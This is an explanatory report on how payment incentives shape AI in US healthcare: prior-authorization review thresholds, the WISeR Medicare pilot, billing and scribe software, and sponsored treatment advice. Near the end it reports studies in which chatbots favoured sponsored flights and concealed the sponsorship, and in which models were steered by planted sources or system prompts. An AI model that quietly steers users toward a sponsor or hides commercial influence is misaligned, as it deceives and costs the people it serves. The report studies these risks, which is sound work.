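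As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 700 score at least 80 percent and 550 score at least 90 percent. With the threshold at 80, reviewers see 300 requests. If eviCore raises it to 90, they see another 150. If they deny one in ten of the additional requests, the change adds 15 denials without anyone rewriting a medical guideline or telling a reviewer to be stricter. Each of those denials would carry a clinical reason and a clinician's name. An outsider who examined them one at a time might find nothing wrong, because the financial choice was about which requests to review.

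The investigation also found that eviCore told insurers they could save three dollars for every dollar they spent on its services. The company replied that it uses the latest medical evidence to make sure patients receive the care they need and avoid services they don't. Sending more requests to a clinician can catch mistakes, and the threshold for review has to be set somewhere. eviCore's choices would be easier to judge if the company published the threshold, any changes to it and the reasons for them.

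### WISeR, where the reward is public

Contracts between insurers and review companies are usually confidential. The US government has published much more about how it rewards such companies in its own pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Since January 2026, the pilot has brought prior authorization for more than a dozen kinds of procedure to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. About 207,500 people in those states had at least one of the procedures in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

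Each state has a private vendor, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, encourages these vendors to use AI. If the man with back pain had traditional Medicare and lived in Ohio, his doctor would have to either get approval before giving him an epidural steroid injection or have the vendor review the bill before Medicare paid it.

The contractors that normally process Medicare claims receive payment for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. WISeR vendors instead earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists four elements of the payment for a refusal. The regional benchmark is the average amount that Medicare spends on an encounter involving that service in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality score,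 which reflects accuracy and timeliness. If the discount is a percentage deduction, the calculation is:

*payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment*

When the doctor skips prior authorization, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on the denied claim.

The vendor earns the payment only if the request fails Medicare's existing coverage criteria and the refusal stands. CMS withholds or takes back the money after a successful appeal. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits vendors' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and speak to another clinician. A vendor receives only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission, so it has a reason to decide correctly the first time.

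### What a wrong refusal is worth

The following example shows how far those safeguards offset the reward. Its numbers are illustrative, but the 20 percent payment rate is the maximum share of savings that Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*.

Suppose a procedure has a benchmark of $10,000, the discount is 10 percent, the payment rate is 20 percent and the quality adjustment leaves the payment unchanged. The vendor earns $10,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 = $1,800 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Now suppose the vendor wrongly refuses 100 patients. Patients or their doctors challenge ten of the refusals, and nine challenges succeed. The vendor keeps 91 payments, so it earns an average of $1,638 per wrong refusal, less the cost of handling the challenges.

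The average depends heavily on the share of refusals that people challenge. If they challenged 60 out of 100 and won 54, it would fall to $828. The share may well be higher in WISeR than in Medicare Advantage, because a doctor who earns a fee for the procedure has a reason to resubmit. But taking back a payment only returns the vendor to where it would have been if it had approved the request, so a wrong refusal becomes unprofitable only if CMS adds a penalty or the extra work costs the vendor enough.

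An audit can add that penalty. If auditors check a share *a* of the wrong refusals that nobody has overturned, recognise every one they check and take back the payment, the penalty that cancels the vendor's expected gain is:

*penalty = payment × (1 − a) / a*

If the auditors check one in 20, the vendor keeps 19 payments for each one it loses. The penalty for the one they catch would have to be $34,200 (19 × $1,800). If they check one in five, it would have to be $7,200.

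CMS's published method reduces a vendor's payments instead of setting a fine for each wrong refusal. According to documents released by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Suppose a vendor earns $1.8 million from 1,000 correct refusals and another $163,800 from 100 wrong ones. If it received a low score, a 5 percent cut to all its payments would leave it about $66,000 better off than without the wrong refusals, while a 10 percent cut would leave it about $33,000 worse off. With 200 wrong refusals, it would be about $115,000 better off even after the 10 percent cut.

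In this example, a percentage cut can discourage a small number of wrong refusals but becomes less effective as the number grows. CMS can go further by withholding payment altogether or removing a vendor from the programme, and a company that hopes for six years of business has a lot to lose. The deterrent therefore depends heavily on whether auditors would notice a pattern of wrong refusals and whether CMS would act on it.

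Appeals also don't protect patients who forgo a procedure. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the right to appeal as applying to denied claims, and a claim exists only if the doctor performs the procedure and bills for it. A patient who decides not to have the injection after hearing that Medicare probably won't pay has no claim to appeal. The vendor can keep its payment unless the doctor resubmits the request.

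### The pilot's first months

Many of the early problems were administrative. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March 2026. Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, was supposed to decide cases within three days, but 459 were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. It took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS told Virtix, the Washington vendor, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.

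About a month before the launch, Ohio's vendor, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software wasn't ready. According to EFF, the company planned to approve every request automatically until the software worked. A patient's chance of approval could therefore depend on whether their state's vendor had finished its software.

The number of refusals is uncertain. EFF counted more than 20,000 by two vendors in the first three months, while Terzo gives 5,944, based on records from the same lawsuit. EFF also found that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. Fierce Healthcare reports that reviewers in traditional Medicare denied 22.5 percent of the much smaller number of requests they received in 2024. That makes Virtix's rate look high, but WISeR deliberately covers services that CMS suspects doctors overuse.

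Waiting times are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously completed in about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. These accounts show real suffering, but they came from doctors who chose to respond to a feedback form, so they may not be typical. The CMS letters don't establish how many patients lost care they needed.

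Delay alone doesn't earn a vendor its payment, and CMS can penalise vendors for it. Much of this harm therefore looks more like the result of a rushed launch than of a bias towards savings. The incentive to save may matter more once the software works and vendors know which refusals doctors tend to contest. Little is publicly known about how the software reaches its recommendations.

The pilot could also grow. A June 2025 CMS planning document lists MRI scans and cancer treatment among the possible additions, according to EFF. But its future is uncertain. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal, while a House committee approved a bill that would cut off the pilot's money. The temporary law that funds the pilot expires on December 11, 2026.

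### The case for review

Some of the care that these reviews target does patients no good and can injure them, so reviewers can protect patients from a doctor's financial interest as well as impose an insurer's. For example, in a 2002 trial with 180 patients, Moseley and colleagues found that surgery to wash out or trim an arthritic knee relieved pain no better than a sham operation in which the surgeon only made incisions. Patients who have such an operation risk bleeding and infection for no benefit, and CMS says that a main purpose of WISeR is to avoid these harms.

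Fraud and inflated prices are a problem too. Traditional Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on severe or chronic wounds, rose from $509.6 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024. Federal inspectors had raised concerns about unusual billing and several cases of fraud. But prior authorization is a weak remedy for much of this increase. KFF found that it came mainly from an 820 percent rise in the average price per service, which reviewing individual requests does not directly lower. In January 2026, CMS introduced a fixed national price, which it expects to reduce spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90 percent.

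In post-acute care, too, both insurers and facilities have financial incentives. Traditional Medicare pays skilled nursing facilities by the day, so a facility can earn more from a longer stay. An insurer that questions every extra day may be wrong about the woman with the shattered shoulder but right about another patient who could have gone home a week earlier. Without the insurer's review, facilities would still have an incentive to extend stays.

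The first study of WISeR's effect on care appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Epidural steroid injections fell by 15 percent relative to the trend in other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out didn't change significantly, which makes it much more likely that the reviews caused the decline. The study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval at all.

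Part of the difference in injections came from growth outside the pilot states. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reproduces raw figures showing that injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent in the others. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the care that patients in the pilot states didn't get was wasteful or necessary, so the reviews may have spared them useless procedures or kept them from getting care they needed.

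The effect on injections also faded, from about 21 percent in the first quarter to about 9 percent in the second. The vendors may have cleared their backlogs, or doctors may have learned to write requests that get approved. Barnett, a physician, said in *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) that doctors may be adapting rapidly. He questioned whether the extra work would be worthwhile if it changes relatively little about who gets care.

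## Documentation and billing tools that raise revenue

Insurers use software to limit what they pay for, while hospitals and clinics use it to earn more from the care they already provide. An ambient scribe drafts the visit note, and coding software suggests billing codes based on it. Either tool can raise the bill without anyone writing anything false.

### From conversation to payment

Suppose the man with back pain sees his doctor at 67, and the doctor also checks his blood pressure and renews his tablets for it. A doctor in a hurry might write only about the back, but a scribe records both problems. US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, depending on how complicated the medical decisions were or how long the visit took. Two problems and a prescription can justify a higher level than one problem. Each level carries a number of relative value units (RVUs), which US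 insurers use to measure and pay for physicians' work. The fuller note therefore supports a higher fee for the same visit.

Where hospitals are paid by diagnosis group, a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia after surgery can raise the payment for a stay. Coding software can search every lab result and note for diagnoses that increase the payment.

Many of the additions are correct. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that busy clinicians often omit long-standing conditions or understate how complex their decisions were.

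But software can also raise the total by correcting only the errors that cost the hospital money. Suppose 100 of a hospital's charts lack a diagnosis that the patient has, and another 100 contain one that the patient doesn't have. Each diagnosis is worth $500. Correcting all 200 errors would leave the hospital's income unchanged, but adding only the missing diagnoses would raise it by $50,000. A reviewer who checked only the additions would approve them all, because each one would be true. Hospitals have some reason to look for overcharges, since overbilling is a legal risk, but vendors tend to advertise revenue. One seller of coding software promises hospitals a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, starting on the first day.

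Some diagnoses are true but make no difference to the patient. The health economist Christopher Whaley, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), says many of the newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate, but that others raise the payment even though they "clinically just don't really matter".

### What scribes do to doctors' billing

Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, measured the effect of scribes on billing at UCSF Health in San Francisco. They took 1.9 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025, of which 1.2 million, by 1,565 physicians, met the criteria for comparing individual visits. Of these physicians, 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes and 867 did not. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences,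 which in its simplest form is:

*effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)*

The subtraction removes changes that affected both groups, such as a busy winter. The researchers also adjusted for each patient's illnesses and insurer, the length of the visit and other factors. The two groups' billing had followed similar trends before the adopters got their scribes, which makes the comparison more convincing.

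Adopters billed 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs) per visit than they otherwise would have (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more per week (0.86 to 2.75). At Medicare's 2025 rates, the weekly increase is worth $3,044 a year per physician, or about $2.1 million across all 698 adopters. Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims.

Adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week. If each of those visits brought in about 2.3 RVUs, they would account for the whole weekly increase, so much of the extra income may have come from seeing more patients. Any effect of richer notes on billing would appear in the increase per visit, which is worth only about $1.30. But that average includes visits after adoption where the doctor left the scribe off, so the effect on visits where it was used could be larger.

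Holmgren and colleagues cannot tell how much of the increase reflects additional services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The steady denial rate doesn't rule out upcoding, because an insurer may pay an inflated claim if the note supports it. Physicians chose whether to adopt a scribe, and the study covers a single health system, which set no additional productivity targets for scribe users. Results might differ at a clinic that did.

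Vendors and their customers report much larger effects. One vendor advertises $13,000 more a year per clinician, over four times the UCSF figure. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Riverside Health in Virginia, published by its scribe vendor, in which physicians' work RVUs rose 11 percent. A study at Texas Oncology found that doctors using scribes documented 4.1 diagnoses per visit, up from 3.0. These results could reflect real differences between health systems, but vendors also have a reason to publicise the customers with the largest gains.

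### The Blue Cross analyses

The insurers' case rests largely on research for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of 31 insurance companies. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, March 2026) examined hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from employer and other commercial plans with about 62 million members. The researchers included only the types of admission that a hospital can code at more than one level of severity, and called an admission complex if the claim listed a complication or second illness that raised the level.

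In the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions coded as complex grew fastest, that share rose from 46.8 to 59.8 percent, compared with a rise from 51.2 to 55.4 percent in the other hospitals. Some difference in growth was inevitable because the researchers chose the first group for its fast growth, but that group also started below the others and finished above them.

Wennberg and colleagues then looked at anaemia caused by heavy bleeding in childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by at least 30 percent, it rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent of maternity admissions. At the others it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.2 percent. They compared the diagnoses with blood transfusions, which appear reliably in claims. In the high-growth hospitals, transfusions rose from 0.8 to 1.2 percent of admissions. The researchers call this relatively flat, although it is a 50 percent increase,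 still far smaller than the tripling in diagnoses.

An anaemia diagnosis can be correct even if the patient didn't receive a transfusion. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that the analysis assumes these patients would normally need one, but doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron or just monitor it.

An audit of patients' charts provides stronger evidence. One Blue Cross company investigated a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions with an anaemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent in two years. The company and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. The company chose an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result, so the audit can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that hospitals can bill for a serious diagnosis in many women who don't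 have it.

### Four estimates of the cost

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) has published several estimates of the cost of this coding that cover different things. In March, its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the national total at about $2.3 billion, the sum of an inpatient and an outpatient estimate. HFMA (2026), the association for healthcare finance managers, links both estimates to the same three years of claims. In September, BCBSA published a new inpatient estimate of $942 million, which compares 2024 and 2025 with 2023, according to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026).

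| Estimate | Spending covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | One anaemia diagnosis in maternity admissions at the hospitals analysed | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| $663 million | Inpatient care nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| At least $1.67 billion | Outpatient care nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| $942 million | Inpatient care paid for by Blue Cross companies | 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 |

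Adding the March and September figures would count some spending twice. Even the smallest figure, $22 million, is uncertain, because the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association attributes it to one year in *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, while Wennberg and colleagues attribute it to the whole study period.

Of the $942 million, $653 million came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of a partial blockage of the intestine rose by 55 percent between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33 percent. The association says that treatment did not increase to match. It also says that some secondary diagnoses can be based on a single lab value, which makes them easy for software to find.

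For the March analysis, Wennberg and colleagues describe how they estimated the effect of coding on spending. They compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level. In simplified form:

*extra spending = admissions × rise in complex share × extra payment per complex admission*

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions, the share coded as complex rises from 50 to 55 percent, and a complex admission pays $5,000 more. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $250,000. The result would be the same if those 50 additional patients really were sicker. The researchers used this method to attribute about a fifth of the 9 percent rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024 to coding. The evidence that care didn't change comes from separate comparisons, such as the one with transfusions.

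### Was AI the cause?

The association inferred much of the AI use behind these figures. It reviewed hospitals where either the hospital or its vendor had announced the use of AI, then looked for similar billing patterns elsewhere. At one hospital, complexity rose by 6.7 percent after the announcement, compared with 0.9 percent at other hospitals in the same state. The comparison is useful, but it covers only one hospital. Extending the conclusion to hospitals with similar patterns is partly circular, because it treats rising complexity as a sign of AI and then treats AI as the cause of the rise.

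The timing is also less clear than the association suggests. Wennberg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found hospitals coding more severe cases from 2012 to 2016 and from 2014 to 2019, before generative AI. They treat 2022–2023 as the period before hospitals used AI heavily, but by the last quarter of 2023, the complex share in the fastest-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2 percent, and more than half of its eventual rise had occurred.

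The association's staff acknowledge some of this uncertainty. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, told CNBC that several factors affect coding and that AI tools are "playing a role". Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct coding" but considered upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

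### The hospitals' reply

In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association calls the insurers' claims unsubstantiated. It says hospital patients are older and sicker, simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, and coding rules have changed.

The move to outpatient care could substantially raise the share of admissions that are complex. If a hospital has 100 admissions, 50 of them complex, and ten simple cases move to a clinic, the complex share rises from 50 to 55.6 percent, although no patient is sicker and no one has changed how they code. That 5.6-point rise is larger than the 4.2-point rise at most of the hospitals Wennberg and colleagues studied.

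The hospital association says patients are sicker, citing a 5 percent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which averages the payment weights of a hospital's patients. But those weights depend on the diagnoses that hospitals record, so more intensive coding would also raise the index.

Neither an ageing population nor the shift to outpatient care explains the maternity figures well. It is hard to see why serious bleeding would triple at some hospitals and hardly change at others. Years of incomplete records would be a better explanation. AI vendors make this argument in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), and the high-growth hospitals did start with about half the anaemia rate of the others. If the others' rate of roughly 8 percent was correct, catching up would explain the rise from 4 to 8 percent, which is about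 half of the total increase. It would not explain the further rise from 8 to 12 percent.

Both associations' members have money at stake. Hospitals earn more when insurers accept the higher codes, and insurers save money if regulators or the public conclude that those codes are inflated. Stronger evidence would come from independent reviewers who checked a random sample of charts from before and after hospitals adopted the software.

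### Medicare Advantage insurers gain from diagnoses too

Insurers object to additional diagnoses when hospitals bill for them, but in Medicare Advantage the same diagnoses can bring insurers more money. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, explain how the government calculates a member's risk score from age, other demographic facts and 115 categories of illness. Simplified, the payment is:

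*payment = base rate × (demographic score + sum of the weights of recorded illnesses)*

Every illness has a positive weight, so recording another one can raise the payment but never lower it. With a base rate of $12,000, recording an illness with a weight of 0.2 brings the insurer another $2,400 a year. Some illnesses have several severity levels, only one of which counts, and the more severe levels generally pay more.

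Insurers had ways to find diagnoses long before ambient scribes. They send staff to assess members at home and review old charts for conditions that doctors didn't report. A scribe can add to these diagnoses by recording more conditions during ordinary visits. The doctor's clinic gets a share of the additional payment only if its contract with the insurer provides one.

The risk-score gap that MedPAC estimates partly reflects missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to list every illness and are known to leave some out. Enache and Rose point out that researchers have no data identifying which patients' diagnoses were upcoded. They had to simulate such data to test their methods, which estimate how much sooner and more often new diagnoses appear in Medicare Advantage.

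Investigators have found more specific grounds for suspicion. The insurer Aetna agreed in March 2026 to pay $117.7 million to resolve allegations of upcoding, according to the American Hospital Association. The association accuses insurers of wanting their members to look sick when the government pays and healthy when the hospital sends a bill. The HHS Office of Inspector General has also audited Blue Cross companies' Medicare Advantage diagnoses. Its *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2024) covers a plan in Michigan.

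Dai and colleagues see a related incentive in English primary care, where the National Health Service also adjusts some payments for recorded diagnoses or activity. They expect scribes to have a smaller effect on payments there than in the United States.

### Hospital software against insurer software

Insurers have responded to higher codes with software of their own. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many claims for the two highest levels of office visit by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. This is called downcoding. Hospitals complain that insurers often downcode claims without reading the medical record, and that many insurers reverse the reduction when a hospital appeals. Chalker says that Blue Cross companies also use AI to review claims, but that a qualified human reviews every clinical denial.

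Hospitals and insurers each cite the other's behaviour to justify their own. Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, complained that in some places patients who arrive at an emergency department with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", according to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*. Hospitals say they need AI to fight denials. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI linked to surge in Medicare Advantage, commercial claims denials* reports figures from the American Hospital Association, which put the rise in denials between 2022 and 2023 at 20.2 percent in commercial plans and 55.7 percent in Medicare Advantage. The association blames AI for part of the increase.

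The contest can continue even if it leaves almost everyone worse off. Suppose ten hospitals each earn $100 million from an insurer, and nine buy software that raises their coded complexity by 5 percent. The insurer then cuts its rates so that it still pays $1 billion in total. Each of the nine now earns about $100.5 million, before paying for the software, while the tenth earns about $95.7 million for the same care as before. The tenth now has a strong reason to buy the software too. If it does, the next round of cuts will bring all ten back to $100 million, minus the cost of the software.

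Dai and colleagues expect something like this to happen. Large hospital systems can afford to adopt the tools early and may collect extra revenue for a while, but clinics that serve poorer patients may adopt late and face lower rates without ever having collected that revenue. Whaley calls the contest an "administrative arms race" and says that the tools on both sides are expensive and have nothing to do with providing appropriate care.

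### How patients pay

Patients can lose money directly through cost sharing, the part of a bill that the insurer leaves them to pay. If a woman owes 20 percent of her hospital bill and an anaemia diagnosis adds $2,000 to it, she pays $400 more for the same care, unless she has reached her plan's annual out-of-pocket limit. A patient whose plan charges a fixed amount per stay would pay nothing extra. The Blue Cross researchers estimated what insurers paid, and Holmgren and colleagues measured what doctors billed, but neither measured what patients paid.

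Higher premiums would spread the cost much more thinly. Over two years, $942 million comes to less than $5 a year for each of the more than 100 million people Blue Cross companies cover. Few people would notice it, and many have employers that pay part of the premium. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* (2026) says billing codes can affect premiums and out-of-pocket costs. That is plausible, since insurers set premiums partly to cover claims, but the Blue Cross estimates don't measure either effect. When Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses, taxpayers bear much of the cost.

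Actuaries at insurers expect the effect on commercial premiums to grow. The consultancy PwC surveyed and interviewed actuaries at 27 US health plans for its forecast of 2027 medical costs, and AI tools that increase providers' revenue ranked first among the factors pushing costs up, according to AJMC (2026). The ranking is evidence of what insurers are planning for, but it reflects actuaries' opinions and does not measure how much the tools raise costs.

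A false diagnosis can also stay in a patient's record after the bill is paid. If the record wrongly says she bled dangerously during one birth, a doctor at her next may order tests or precautions she doesn't need. Vanessa Moldovan, who works for a company that makes billing automation software, told CNBC she worries about people trusting AI-generated information in records too much. The maternity audit suggests such errors can be common at a single hospital system, but it did not examine whether they changed anyone's later care.

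Fuller notes can help patients too. If a scribe records a chronic illness that a hurried doctor would have left out, another doctor may treat it earlier. Studies have found that scribes reduce burnout among doctors, and the extra visits at UCSF may have helped some patients get appointments. A patient can benefit from the better note and still pay more because of the billing codes that software drew from it.

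## Treatment advice that favours a payer, hospital or sponsor

Unlike billing software, software that advises doctors can change the treatment itself. In the clearest proven case, a drug maker paid for the advice, which came from software much simpler than today's language models.

### Practice Fusion's pain alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patients' records. The software could show a doctor an alert during a visit if the patient's record met certain criteria. In January 2020 the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain, and had promised a good return on the investment because the alert would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid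 maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

The opioid maker appeared in the settlement only as "Pharma Co. X", according to Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020). Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to federal charges, some of which concerned its payments to Practice Fusion.

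The department also alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 similar deals with drug companies. Sponsors allegedly helped to choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it and in some cases wrote its text. A sponsor could use any of these powers to raise sales without making a false statement. If one respected guideline recommends starting a drug at a blood pressure of 130 and another at 140, a sponsor that picks the first gets its drug recommended to patients in between, and each alert still cites a real guideline. Mandl's term "biomarkup" covers this kind of choice. Some of Practice Fusion's alerts, however, did not reflect accepted medical standards. The company settled the allegations about the 13 other deals without a finding of liability.

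The effect on patients is less clear. The department says doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after seeing sponsored alerts, but it gives no total, and doctors would have written some of them anyway. The case is therefore much stronger evidence of payment and intent than of how much prescribing changed.

The deal became public through a federal investigation. Practice Fusion's parent company, Allscripts, had hinted at a settlement in an earnings report the year before, as Muoio notes in *Allscripts' Practice Fusion admits to illegal kickbacks from opioid maker*. The department did not explain what first drew investigators' attention, but it described evidence of payments, sales pitches and design decisions, and did not need to count injured patients.

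Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including a criminal fine of about $25.4 million. It also had to publish documents about its conduct and let an independent organisation review any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

### Where interests can enter a language model

An investigator could read the criteria that triggered the pain alert, but a language model has no comparable rule to read, and a financial interest can influence it at several points.

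A model trained on medical records learns from decisions that payment methods have influenced. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) describes a problem with learning from doctors' responses to AI advice, using the example of a primary care doctor who rejects a recommendation and refers the patient to someone else. Under fee-for-service, the referral produces more billable visits, and nobody penalises the delay before therapy starts. If the clinic earned more when patients recovered sooner, the doctor would have a reason to accept the recommendation. A developer who treats every rejection as a sign of bad advice may therefore train the model to give advice that suits the clinic's payment contract. Acceptances can mislead too, because a doctor who accepts 95 percent of recommendations may not be checking them.

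Models can also learn insurers' rules from their training data. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compared how well models anticipated denials under step therapy, in which an insurer covers a drug only after the patient has tried a preferred, often cheaper one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly perfect, while GPT-4o earned full credit in only half of the 16 scenarios. This knowledge helps when a doctor wants a request approved. It could do harm if a model suggested the insurer's preferred drug when a doctor asked which drug was best, but the study tested letters, not treatment advice.

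After a model's initial training, developers hire people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then fine-tune it to produce answers like the ones these people prefer. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) note in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for one early model, InstructGPT. Kohane, a co-author, told Harvard Magazine that this human feedback raises deeper ethical questions than biased data does, because it teaches a system whose perspectives to prioritise.

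Political interests seem to have shaped one model this way. Anibal, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whether China's zero-COVID policy had violated civil liberties. The answer was an unreserved defence of the policy, while the answer to a question about the US response to the pandemic included arguments on both sides. The researchers think fine-tuning is the likely cause, and found no public description of that part of the training. The example concerns health policy, but a company could also fine-tune a model to favour a drug.

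The organisation that deploys a model can influence it much more easily through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question and that the user normally doesn't see. A hospital could tell a model to suggest its own imaging centre whenever a scan is reasonable. The man with back pain would still get defensible advice, and the hospital could change the instruction in a minute without retraining the model.

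Many tools also search for documents and base their answers on what they find, which gives sponsors a reason to write pages for the model to read. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how marketers do this. They write text that closely matches likely questions, so that the search finds it, and add material that moves the product up in the final answer. Then they ask AI systems the same questions repeatedly to see how often the product appears. A reader may never learn that a commercial source influenced the answer. A clinician tool that searches only medical journals should be harder to influence this way than one that searches the open web.

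*The Illusion of Choice* tested what happens when someone controls both a model's documents and its instructions. The researchers planted misleading sources and told the model to present the evidence strategically. People who relied on the model made correct decisions up to 50 percentage points less often. The decisions were artificial and had known right answers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a clinic.

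Commercial influence on medical answers will be hard to notice without a record of what models recommended before it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) is an attempt to create one for mental health. It records the treatments 41 models recommended across 19 cases, before marketers have reliable ways to influence those recommendations.

### The growth hormone demonstration

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to show how much a single instruction can change medical advice. Their case is a 14-year-old boy whose height has always been at the 10th percentile for his age. In a stimulation test, his growth hormone peaked at 8 nanograms per litre, below the usual US threshold of 10 but above the threshold of 7 used in many other countries. He has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are not developing late. Two years of daily injections might make him slightly taller or have no effect.

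The researchers gave GPT-4 the same facts about a patient each time and asked it to take the perspective of his doctor, insurer or parents. It supported treatment as the doctor but not as the insurer, as in Kohane's similar example.

Yu and colleagues explain the disagreement with medical decision analysis, which separates the chance of an outcome from its value to a particular person. A simplified version for this case is:

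*value of treatment = chance of growth × value of growth − burden of injections − cost*

Suppose the injections have a 50 percent chance of working. The boy values the extra height at 10 points and counts the injections as a burden of 3. His family pays nothing, so treatment is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 points to him. The insurer accepts these figures but subtracts 6 points for the price of the drug, which brings the total to −4. The two sides agree on every medical fact, so a more accurate model would not settle whether to treat him.

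This demonstration used one case and a model that is now several generations old. The researchers also told GPT-4 openly which side to take, and a model that follows instructions should be able to argue for either. The example does not show that any insurer has deployed such a prompt, or that a model would take the insurer's side on a weaker hint. Tests in 2026 have given newer models weaker hints, mostly involving sponsors rather than insurers.

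### Sponsored flights and a short request

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a travel-booking site. The system prompt encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost about half as much.

Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. On average, the models recommended it to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor.

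In another test, the user asked to book a specific unsponsored flight. When a model brought up a sponsored alternative, it did not disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. Fact-checking would have missed this problem, because the researchers found no false statements about either flight in the models' replies. Claude 4.5 Opus almost always left out the sponsorship, even though it never or almost never praised the sponsored flight more highly.

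Telling a model to put users first did not always help. GPT-5.1's rate of recommending the sponsored flight was often above 90 percent even when the researchers told it to act only in the customer's interest. Most other models recommended the sponsored flight less often when given this instruction, but many still recommended it some of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten openly downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models chose the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53 percent. When the researchers added a short request to the user's message for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1 percent and zero respectively.

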